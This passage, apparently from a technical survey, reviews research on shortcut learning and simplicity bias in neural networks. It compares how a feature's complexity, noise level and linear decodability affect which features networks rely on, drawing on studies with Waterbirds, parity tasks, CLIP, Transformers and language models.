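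After the network has learned the shortcut, the best it can do with that feature alone is to output log(λ/(1 − λ)) with the shortcut's sign. Qiu and colleagues prove that the gradient for the core feature is then

4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would be if the two features were uncorrelated. This is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. At 0.95 it is 0.19, the same reduction that the two-coefficient Waterbirds model gave for the bird, although both features in that model were linear. The shortcut's degree doesn't appear in this formula. It affects when the reduction begins, since the network learns a simpler shortcut sooner. The proof assumes that one part of the network has learned the shortcut perfectly while the rest still outputs almost nothing, and it doesn't follow training from start to finish.

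In the experiments, the researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continual supply of new examples and counted the epochs until its decisions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. Learning time varied little with λ up to about 0.8, but rose steeply at higher values.

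Even when the two features agreed on 99% of the examples, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly. Shah and colleagues observed complete neglect, but under different conditions. Here, the network keeps training on the remaining 1% of examples, which favour the core feature, and it can't memorise them because the data never repeat. On limited datasets, many of the networks trained on parities never learned the core feature well. Shah and colleagues also found exclusive reliance on a linear feature that sometimes failed, in an experiment where noise is an important factor.

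The structure of the functions also affected the order of learning. When the shortcut was a 4-bit parity and the core feature was a 10-bit parity, the network learned the shortcut first and the core feature much later. With a degree-7 staircase as the shortcut and a degree-14 staircase as the core feature, it learned parts of both at the same time, beginning with the low-degree terms. Some methods for correcting shortcuts stop training early and treat the misclassified examples as exceptions to the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that these methods identified the exceptions well for the parities but poorly for the staircases. Methods that rely on the network learning the shortcut first can therefore fail even when the shortcut has half the degree of the core feature.

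### The same nonlinearity in different directions

None of the measures so far takes the network's architecture into account. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, kept the nonlinearity constant and changed only the direction of the feature in input space. The two classes formed circles, one inside the other, in a two-dimensional plane, and all other input dimensions contained Gaussian noise. Rotating the plane changes which combinations of pixels separate the classes, but not the shape or size of the boundary between them.

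A sufficiently wide fully connected network learned the boundary regardless of the plane's direction, which fits Li, Zhang and Arora's proof about rotated inputs. But a ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, seldom generalised when the plane had a random direction. One comparison used two datasets whose planes shared one axis but differed in the other. The ResNet18 found the circular boundary in the first dataset. In the second, it missed the signal along the axis that differed and fitted the training examples using noise instead.

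Movahedi and colleagues explain this using the gradient of the output with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x), which gives the direction in which a small change to the image affects the output most. They average the matrix

∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

over random starting weights and random inputs. The directions with large eigenvalues are those to which the architecture is sensitive before training. They propose that training can bend the decision boundary only along these directions. They support this with an analysis of simple networks at the start of training, then with experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10.

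The experiment has only one informative feature, so it shows what a network can learn but not which of two features the network would favour. But it rules out any account in which the shape of the boundary alone determines difficulty. Two features with the same number of pieces and the same frequency can differ in difficulty for a ResNet, even if a fully connected network learns them equally well.

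### Spatial frequency in large models

Counting pieces or measuring degree is impractical for photographs because nobody knows the exact function that relates pixels to labels. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* instead measures a trained model's sensitivity to the spatial frequencies of an image. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness or colour, and high frequencies to fine detail.

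The method splits each of two images from different classes into low-, middle- and high-frequency bands. It then gradually replaces one band of the first image with the same band of the second, leaving the other bands unchanged. The model's sensitivity to that band is the sum of the changes in the logit along the way, divided by the distance between the two versions of the band. The measure of simplicity bias is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity.

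One test of the new ratio used versions of CLIP with progressively smoother activation functions, which should strengthen the bias towards simple functions. In a fine-tuned CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier measure, based on sensitivity to the whole image, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. With a ResNet-101, the new ratio rose overall from 0.57 to 1.34, but not at every step. Models with a stronger bias tended to do better on images from a changed distribution, while more complex models withstood direct adversarial attacks better.

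These results suggest that the ratio reflects real differences between large models. But spatial frequency describes the pattern in the image, while the other measures describe the rule that connects the pattern to the label. Suppose the left and right halves of an image are each either bright or dark, and the label depends on whether they match. The patterns have a low spatial frequency, but the rule is a 2-bit parity, which no linear classifier can learn. Conversely, a single bright pixel, like the ones Wu and colleagues added to CIFAR-10, contains high spatial frequencies as strongly as low ones, but a linear classifier can easily use it.

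## Noise level

Two features can have the same scale and need the same straight boundary, yet one can predict the label more reliably because it contains less noise. According to several theories, networks favour the less noisy feature. But "noise" refers to two problems, which affect training differently.

### Label noise and feature noise

Here, a feature has label noise if it predicts the wrong label on some examples, even if every recorded label is correct. The background in Waterbirds, for example, has 5% label noise. A clearer photograph wouldn't reduce this noise, since a gull in a forest is still a waterbird.

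Feature noise is random variation in the feature's value. For instance, fog might make a lake harder to tell from a meadow. If the variation differs from pixel to pixel, a model can reduce it by averaging over pixels.

Label noise lowers predictivity directly, but feature noise lowers it only by pushing some examples across the decision boundary. Suppose a feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ, and its predictivity is about 98% at σ = 0.5, 84% at σ = 1 and 54% at σ = 10. Rescaling the feature changes its magnitude but not this ratio or its predictivity.

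The table compares the two kinds of noise in a linear model with one feature, squared loss and unlimited data. The figures follow from the formula for how a weight changes during training, and the initial speed is relative to a noiseless feature's.

| Feature | Predictivity | Initial speed of the weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label noise on 5% of examples | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
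| Feature noise with σ = 0.61 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Feature noise leaves the initial learning speed unchanged because upward and downward variations cancel in the average gradient. It lowers the final weight because a large weight would amplify the noise. Label noise lowers both the speed and the weight, making them proportional to 2α − 1, where α is the feature's predictivity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives a condition for a shortcut to grow faster than the core feature, and this condition contains the same factor.

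With unlimited data, a feature with less feature noise is more useful but no faster to learn at the start. With only n examples, the chance error in the average gradient is about σ/√n, so a feature with σ = 10 needs 100 times as many examples as one with σ = 1 to stand out as clearly. The cleaner feature is easier in the sense that a model can find it from fewer examples.

### Theories that compare noise

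In their work on model size, Sagawa and colleagues compare features by a quantity they call the spurious-core information ratio,

r = σ²_core / σ²_spu,

where σ²_core and σ²_spu are the noise variances of the core feature and the shortcut. In their simulation, 100 coordinates carry the core feature and another 100 carry the shortcut. Each core coordinate averages +1 or −1 according to the label, and each shortcut coordinate does the same according to the shortcut's value, which matches the label on 90% of the 3,000 training examples. Because the signals have equal size, r compares only the noise. The main setting has σ²_core = 100 and σ²_spu = 1, so r = 100.

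Averaging the 100 core coordinates reduces their noise from σ = 10 to σ = 1. The remaining feature noise limits the core feature to 84% accuracy at best. A model can read the shortcut almost perfectly, but label noise limits the shortcut's accuracy to 90% on the training set, where it is still the better predictor.

Sagawa and colleagues gave the exceptions extra weight in the loss, which removes this advantage for a model too small to memorise. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%. Large models fitted every training example, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise about 300 exceptions, whereas one that uses the core feature has to memorise about 480 examples on which noise hides the right answer. Large models no longer did worse than small ones when the researchers made the shortcut match the label only half the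 time, or made it noisy enough to bring r well below 1.

Their theorem concerns a max-margin classifier with enough noise coordinates to memorise examples. If the shortcut is almost free of feature noise, the core feature has a noise variance of at least 1, and at most one example in 2,001 is an exception to the shortcut, the error on the worst group is at least two thirds. The proof compares weight norms, as Puli and colleagues' does, but the shortcut needs no advantage in scale, because the core feature is noisy and the norm needed to use it grows with the size of the whole training set. Puli and colleagues needed a large-scale shortcut because their core feature was exact.

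Sagawa and colleagues call the less noisy feature more informative, not easier. They describe the two features in their simulation as "equally easy to learn", so the main difference is how many examples the model must memorise when it relies on each one.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) relates a feature's simplicity to its noise-to-signal ratio, R = σ/‖v‖, where σ is the noise and v is the vector that represents the feature in the input. The paper proves that, early in the training of a two-layer network, the core feature contributes at most roughly √2 R_s/R_c to the output, where s stands for shortcut and c for core. If the shortcut's ratio is a hundredth of the core feature's, the bound is about 0.014. The bound holds even when the core feature agrees with the class more often than the shortcut does, so at this stage the shortcut's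 low feature noise can outweigh its higher label noise.

### Cleaner or more useful?

A network may favour a cleaner feature simply because it gives better predictions. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, make this explicit for a regression problem. The label is a core signal plus noise of variance η²_core. In training, the shortcut is the label plus noise of variance η²_spu. The model with the lowest loss gives the core feature a share of

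η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

and the shortcut the rest. With variances of 1 for the core feature and 4 for the shortcut, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If the variances are the other way round, it gets 20%. This is the standard way to combine two noisy measurements, and it doesn't require any bias towards simple functions.

The preference still hurts performance when the shortcut stops working. Ye and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network and retrain its last layer on data where the shortcut is pure noise. If the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut, the loss after long training is at most (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) times the lowest possible loss. If the core feature is noisier, the loss can be many times the minimum, because the first layer has mixed a little of the core signal with a lot of the shortcut, and amplifying the core signal also amplifies the shortcut's noise.

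To test this on Waterbirds, they flipped between 0% and 10% of the labels while keeping the background mismatched in 5% of images. They trained a network on these labels, retrained its last layer on images where the background was uninformative, and tested it against the true labels. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 95.0% to 87.6% as the share of flipped labels rose. When they instead retrained the last layer on features chosen without labels from a pretrained network, accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 93.1%. The last layer was trained on equally noisy labels in both cases, so most of the damage must have come from what the network learned in the main training run.

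In the theory, the shortcut has feature noise, but this experiment varies label noise. With 10% of labels flipped, the bird matches the label on 90% of the training examples and the background matches it on 95%. The network may therefore have shifted away from the bird because the background is more predictive, so the shift doesn't establish that noise makes a feature harder to learn.

Shah and colleagues give a clearer case of a network choosing the less predictive feature. One coordinate of their data is noisy and linear. On 90% of examples, it lies between 0.1 and 1 in the positive class and between −1 and −0.1 in the negative class. On the other 10%, it lies anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class, so a threshold at zero gets half of these examples right, and 95% of all examples. Every other coordinate is a 7-slab that determines the label perfectly.

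Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to about 50%, and the networks were invariant to the slabs. As in the noiseless data, there were enough examples for the networks to learn the slabs perfectly without the linear coordinate. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change the outcome.

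Here the simpler boundary outweighed both the noise and the lower predictivity. All the unreliable examples fall in the narrow band around zero, so a network could have used the linear coordinate outside the band and the slabs inside it. Instead, the networks must have fitted most of the examples the linear coordinate gets wrong in a way that didn't generalize, since training accuracy rose to between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what that coordinate allows.

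### Noisy parities in Transformers and MLPs

For a parity, feature noise and label noise amount to the same thing, because flipping any one of its bits reverses the answer. If each of k bits flips with probability p, the parity of the noisy bits is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^k) / 2.

If each bit is flipped independently with probability p = 0.1, the parity of the bits keeps its original value 90% of the time for one bit, 70% for four and 55% for ten. The same amount of feature noise therefore makes a more complex feature less predictive, so an experiment that varies complexity has to control predictivity separately.

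Paren sets the noise level by flipping one relevant bit in a chosen fraction of the examples. The length of the bit string, d, sets the complexity. The label depends on half of the bits, and the network has to learn which half. There are 12,870 possible halves at d = 16 and 705,432 at d = 22. Paren compares a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain fully connected network, with a small Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

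Without noise, the MLP and the Transformer both reliably learned 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples in 10,000 training steps. With 80,000 examples, the MLP learned 22-bit strings, but the Transformer's test accuracy at 16 bits fell from 100% to 73.6%. Its training accuracy was also low, so it was learning too slowly to finish, not overfitting. With ten times as many steps, it learned 18-bit strings perfectly from the same 80,000 examples. More distinct examples seem to slow the Transformer down, but Paren has not identified why.

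Paren then varied predictivity from 0.6 to 1. Noise reduced the accuracy of both architectures, but it affected the MLP more because it often memorised the noisy examples. The Transformer lost more accuracy as the strings grew longer. One dataset combined five features, from a 4-bit parity that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer reached nearly 78%, far above the best MLP and close to the 80% that the 8-bit parity alone would give. With much more data, the MLPs did better.

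Another dataset had one perfect parity feature and five weak ones that were each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five weak features is right only 68% of the time, so a model needs the perfect feature to do well. When trained on 8,000 examples, both architectures struggled to use the perfect feature if it had 10 or more bits, unless the weak features had only two bits each.

The comparison between architectures is seriously limited because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting, and Paren trained only the Transformer with dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorisation. The Transformer's tolerance of noise may therefore come partly from the training settings, and Paren attributes its results to the architectures together with these choices.

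### When noise changes the best rule

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, compare Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. They flip input bits at random but leave the labels unchanged, then ask whether a network trained on the noisy inputs has learned the rule for clean inputs.

Transformers learned some rules well despite noise. In one task, the label was the majority value of 5 of the 20 input bits, and each network trained on 2,000 noisy examples. Peters and colleagues trained 300 networks of each kind with different settings. At modest noise levels, the median Transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM. With noise, Transformers also learned the parity of 4 of 20 bits more often than LSTMs did, even where the two were about equally successful without it.

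Unlike many other rules, these are still the best way to predict the label when the inputs are noisy. Suppose instead that the label is 1 only when two bits are both 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. If both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both original bits were 1 is 0.7², or 0.49. It is therefore best to always predict 0, which is right 75% of the time. Applying the true rule to the noisy bits is right only 74.5% of the time.

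Noise tends to make the best predictor simpler, as it does here. Peters and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity, which adds up, over all the bits, the probability that flipping that bit changes the output. For a random function of n bits, sensitivity is n/2 on average. They prove that for large n the best predictor from noisy inputs has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

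This is 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.24n at p = 0.3.

Peters and colleagues trained Transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few of 10 bits. The Transformers predicted labels from noisy inputs almost as well as possible, but they typically failed on clean inputs. Any learner that minimised its errors on noisy data would also depart from the true rule, so this result alone isn't evidence of a simplicity bias.

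In a second experiment, Peters and colleagues isolated the bias by searching for a rule that predicts noisy data almost as well as the best predictor but is far more sensitive. Under the rule they chose, the label is 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and bits flip with probability 0.2. Transformers moved towards the best predictor, which is simpler, although the true rule would have been almost as accurate. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but because they memorised the training set. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded high sensitivity, Transformers could learn the true rule, but only if the term's strength was within a narrow range.

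Noise can therefore hide a feature, and it can also reduce a complex rule's accuracy to nearly that of a simple one, so that a preference for simple functions determines which rule is learned. This second effect requires fairly heavy noise. In these experiments on small random functions, the true rule usually remained the best predictor at flip rates below about 0.1.

### The price of a rule and the price of its errors

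Marty and colleagues put complexity and noise on a common scale by measuring both in bits. Imagine a sender who must transmit the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a prediction rule p, then the extra information that the receiver needs to recover the exact labels. The total length is

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is the length of the rule. The sum is the cross-entropy loss on the training set, measured in bits, so an example costs 1 bit if the rule gives the right label a probability of 0.5, and 4.3 bits at 0.05.

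For N examples, the expected total is L(p) + N·c(p), where c(p) is the average cost of an example. Label noise limits how low that cost can go. For a feature with predictivity α, the best rule that uses it alone costs

−α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

bits per example, if the feature is equally reliable in both classes. This is 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.81 bits at 75%.

The preferred feature can switch, as in this example with invented rule lengths. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 50 bits and is right 95% of the time, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,000 bits and is always right.

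| Training examples | Total for the background rule | Total for the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 336 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 3,000 | 909 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,914 bits | 1,000 bits |

The bird rule gives a shorter total description than the background rule after about 3,300 examples. If the background rule were right only 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 2,000 examples, and at 99% it would come at about 11,800. Noise in the bird feature delays the switch. If the bird rule were right 98% of the time and the background rule 95%, the switch would come at about 6,600 examples.

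Marty and colleagues tested these predictions with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit always determined the label and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had more. When colour was less predictive, the networks switched to the digit with fewer examples, as the theory predicts.

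In another setting, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also added a watermark that showed how to interpret the colour, so the two together determined the label. Using the watermark required the network to memorise 100 patterns. The networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermark as the dataset grew. More data can therefore also make a network rely less on the core feature if that feature is noisy and a complex alternative is less noisy.

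Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Part of this agreement comes from how Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule. They make every feature except one uninformative, train networks on increasing amounts of these data, and add up how much worse each network predicts new examples than the final one. A rule is short, on this measure, if the network learns it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts how features compete from how quickly a similar network learns each one alone, but doesn't explain why one takes longer than another. Feature noise may also lengthen the measured rule, since a noisy feature takes more examples to find.

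Even so, the account may explain the noisy linear experiment. Without a rule, a network loses about 1 bit per example, so a rule it can learn from n examples is at most roughly n bits long. If a shortcut is already right 95% of the time, the better rule can save only 0.29 bits per example, and it may take up to 3.5n examples for the savings to make up for the rule's length. Shah and colleagues' networks could thus have had enough data to learn the slabs by themselves but too little to learn them in place of the linear coordinate. A result from Paren is consistent with this. When one parity was right 85% of the time and a rival varied in length and predictivity, both architectures always used the more predictive of the two once they had at least 80,000 examples.

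## Linear decodability

A feature is linearly decodable, and easy in this sense, if a linear classifier can read it from the activity of a network that hasn't yet learned the task. Researchers can measure this even on photographs, where they can't count linear pieces.

Researchers call the procedure linear probing. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its parameters stay fixed.
2. Pass a set of inputs through it and record the activity of one layer as a vector for each input.
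3. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature's value from that vector.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

In Waterbirds, a probe for the background would learn to predict water or land, regardless of the bird. Bird and background should be uncorrelated in the probe's data. If they matched as often as they do in Waterbirds, a probe for the bird could reach 95% accuracy by using the background.

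The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute the feature by itself. *Use and usability* (2026) describes simple decoders as a proxy for the information available to the next layer of a network. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes decodability from encoding, which requires only that the activity carry some information about the feature. Decodability also depends on the type of classifier and how much error is allowed. No layer can contain more information about a bird than the photograph does, but a later layer can present that information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

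### The same feature in different representations

Suppose the feature is whether two bits match, where each bit is +1 or −1. This is a 2-bit parity, or the XOR function with its outputs swapped. A linear classifier trained on the bits with cross-entropy loss ends with zero weights and performs at chance, although some lines classify three of the four combinations correctly.

Random ReLU units with untrained Gaussian weights compute max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) from two ±1 bits. Since max(0, u) equals (u + |u|)/2, each unit's output includes the term |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂|/2. This term is |w₁ + w₂|/2 when the bits match and |w₁ − w₂|/2 when they differ, so a linear classifier can combine the units' outputs to determine whether the bits match.

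With three units, perfect classification is possible in 15 of 16 random draws. It fails only if all the units are zero on the same two inputs and those inputs have opposite answers. With ten units, the chance of failure is about 4 in a million. The feature remains the same function of the input, but it goes from undecodable to perfectly decodable because the representation changes.

A result in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) implies that two wide enough random ReLU layers will very probably make any two finite sets of inputs linearly separable, provided the sets don't overlap. The width that guarantees this can grow exponentially as the gap between the sets shrinks relative to the size of the inputs. Whether a feature is linearly decodable in principle is therefore not very informative. A useful comparison of features needs a particular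 network and a limited number of training examples for the probe.

Pretraining also changes which feature is easier. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats and measured how well the true label and a shortcut label aligned with the network's NTK. When training started from random weights, the shortcut label aligned better both early and late in training, and the network relied on the shortcut. With ImageNet weights, the true label aligned better throughout, and the network relied more on it. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had much of what it needed to tell them apart. NTK alignment and probe accuracy are different measures, but both depend on the network's initial weights.

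### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether decodability before training predicts what a network represents afterwards. They used two image datasets:

- Navon images show a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. There are 3,250 images, which cover every pair of different letters in five positions.
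- Trifeature images show one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. There are 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

They probed AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and ResNet-50. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the best, so that poor tuning would not hurt the results.

Much of this information was already decodable from untrained networks. In Trifeature, colour was the most decodable feature in both architectures, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour with 100% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50 (chance was 14.3%). In Navon, probe accuracy for both shape and texture was above 60% from AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only about 25% from ResNet-50 (chance was 4.3%). Accuracy fell through AlexNet's later layers, so decodability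 depends on the layer as well as the network.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify one feature while the others were irrelevant. The relevant feature became more decodable unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The irrelevant features became less decodable than before training but stayed above chance. The untrained network is an important baseline because high probe accuracy alone doesn't establish that training produced a feature. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (2023) notes that some earlier studies of language found similar probe accuracies for random and pretrained representations.

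In the next experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape was much less so. When they were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. Training thus favoured whichever feature was easier to decode beforehand.

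This agreement rests on only two pairs of features. Colour may also have been favoured for other reasons, since a single pixel of the object is enough to identify its colour. The experiments also measured decodability rather than reliance, so they don't establish which feature determined the networks' answers.

When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second was only correlated with the label, training usually made the second feature less decodable or left its decodability unchanged. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the two features matched in 90% of images, when training made the second feature slightly more decodable.

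### When the easier feature is less predictive

Hermann and Lampinen used a third dataset to measure feature reliance directly. Each input had 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a linear classifier could extract, and the other 16 carried a difficult feature that required an XOR. The difficult feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy one's varied from 0.5 to 1. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples, then tested its use of each feature on data in which the other was uninformative.

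The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature's predictivity was only 0.8. A statistically optimal classifier would follow the difficult feature whenever the two disagreed, because the difficult feature alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, while the easy feature alone gives only 4 to 1.

Decodability before training matched this preference. In one set of runs, a probe on the untrained network decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but couldn't decode the difficult one above chance, though these numbers are specific to the network and probe. In a similar experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear feature of 32 bits was at least 98% decodable from an untrained network.

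In those runs, where the easy feature's predictivity was 0.65, the network learned that feature first, and both its use and its decodability peaked early. Both then declined, though not to chance, as the network learned the difficult feature. Initial decodability therefore predicted the order of learning better than it predicted final reliance. The training set was small, and under Marty and colleagues' description-length account, more data could shift the point at which the network switches to the difficult feature.

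Linear probes on the trained networks could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it didn't predict the label, but they could decode the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes with 2,048 examples did little better, so nonlinear encoding alone doesn't explain the linear probes' failure. A probe could still recover an individual input bit with about 80% accuracy, but the network no longer preserved the combination of bits that made up the difficult feature.

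### Early layers and early learning

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) defines simple features as those that are quick to learn, available in layers close to the input, and likely to spread through the later layers. Its method, the feature sieve, is meant to remove these features so that the network has to learn others.

A small auxiliary network reads an intermediate layer of the main network and learns to predict the label from the features already there. Its gradients don't reach the main network, so it can't create new features there. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and changes the main network's earlier layers until the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability. This erases the features the auxiliary network was using. Placing the auxiliary network at a later layer, or making it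 deeper, lets it find more complex features. Validation accuracy determines both settings, so the method needs no prior list of simple features.

Tiwari and Shenoy warn that simple, spurious, early-layer and early-learned features don't correspond one to one, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A simple feature may be the best predictor in a given dataset, for example. Other experiments support the warning. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects. The networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest, yet shape accounted for the most variation in their later layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that earlier blocks of layers typically encode the spurious feature and later blocks lose the core feature, but where the encoding happens depends heavily on the dataset and architecture.

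The sieve's results also show that a network may make little use of a decodable feature. Tiwari and Shenoy trained networks on pairs of digits and photographs like those of Shah and colleagues. With standard training, the photograph's class was partly decodable in the earlier layers, but less so in the later ones, where the digit dominated. The sieve made the digit less decodable and the photograph more so. But when the digits were randomised, accuracy was only 62.4% with the sieve, compared with 58.1% after standard training. The sieve had removed the network's reliance on digits but produced little useful reliance on photographs.

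The sieve worked far better on coloured digits, where accuracy with randomised colours rose from 57.0% to 99.5%. On CelebA, accuracy on the exceptions rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. Standard training had made gender, the shortcut, more decodable than hair colour, and the sieve reversed this. Hair colour seems visually simpler than gender, so the shortcut was probably not the simpler feature in every sense.

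### The scale and cost of decoding

Probe accuracy is a poor measure of the scale at which a network encodes a feature, because the probe can multiply a small signal by a large weight. If one unit contains 3·background and another contains 0.01·bird, a probe without a penalty on its weights can eventually read both perfectly. The next layer, trained by gradient descent, would learn from the first unit 90,000 times faster.

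*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that perfectly computes an easy linear feature and a difficult nonlinear one, each with a separate output. Both features must be linearly decodable from the last hidden layer, because the output layer is a linear classifier. Yet the easy feature explains more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the difficult one only about 5%. Training the difficult feature first narrows the gap, so part of the gap comes from the order of learning.

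The difference affects what later classifiers learn. In 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on representations like these, with labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, even though both were equally decodable. The sharing rule for redundant features in a linear model gives a rough estimate of this bias. If each feature occupied a single direction and the easy one had ten times the variance, it would contribute about 91% of the output.

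Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to decode a feature. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measures this difficulty as a description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values in blocks when a classifier trained on the previous blocks encodes each new block. Like Marty and colleagues' measure of a rule, the description length is greater when a feature takes more examples to learn.

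In a synthetic test, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, its description was slightly shorter than the shortcut's, and the network classified exceptions to the shortcut perfectly even when they made up only 0.1% of the training data. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description was about 1,000 times longer than the shortcut's, and the network kept misclassifying exceptions even when they were a large part of the data.

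Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on 20 grammar tasks and measured the smallest share of exceptions needed for nearly perfect performance. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. But they didn't freeze the models when measuring description length, so the result connects competition between features with how easily the model learns each one alone. It isn't direct evidence about linear probes.

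They also note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer to showing this by changing how easily a model can tell which language a text is in. Splitting text into characters instead of words makes the language harder to identify, because the model has to combine many characters. Models trained this way generalised better from one language to the other. Writing one language in capitals made it easier to identify again, and generalisation got worse.

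### Probing recent language models

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide the best recent evidence for linear decodability as a predictor. They take a relation that a language model already knows, such as the continent of each place, and give every answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tune the model on the new labels for some places without explaining the rule, then test it on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

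Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was trained to read the original answer from the model's activity at the name of the place. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with later generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers and training examples, how often the names occurred in pretraining text, and how accurately the model recalled the original facts.

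Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so memorising each place separately was always an alternative. Linear decodability predicted when the model would use the shared feature instead. But the experiment doesn't test which of two general features a model would use, so it is weaker evidence about shortcuts. The probe also uses only the 16 directions in which the activity varies most, each rescaled to the same variance. A feature encoded at too small a scale can fall outside these directions, so scale may contribute to the result.

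### Decodable but unused

Predicting which features a network will use from its untrained state is different from inferring which features a trained network uses. Suppose a trained network's last hidden layer contains one unit for the background and one for the bird. A probe would read both features perfectly whether the output was the background unit alone or the bird unit alone. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) makes the same point about methods that retrain only a network's final layer, which can change how much each feature contributes to the output but not what is decodable from the layers below.

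In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify handwritten digits drawn in ten textures. The classifiers used ten fixed representations, including raw pixels, random networks and pretrained ones. When texture was unrelated to the digit during training, they correctly identified 58.9% of digits on test images where the two conflicted. When texture always matched the digit during training, they identified only 0.5% correctly and chose the texture's class 97.5% of the time, even though the encoders were the same and the digits were therefore still available to a linear classifier. When texture matched on 75% of training images, the classifiers still followed the digit slightly more often than the texture, so the texture's predictivity also had a strong effect.

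Reducing a model's reliance on a feature can make that feature easier to decode. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports this for methods meant to stop language models from using shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues found that both features in their Boolean tasks stayed in the representation.

To find out whether a network uses a decodable feature, researchers have to change its activity and observe the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this for vision transformers that count objects, by replacing the activity at some image positions with activity from another image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from those positions,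 yet replacing the activity there changed the answer.

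## Which kind of easiness gradient starvation depends on

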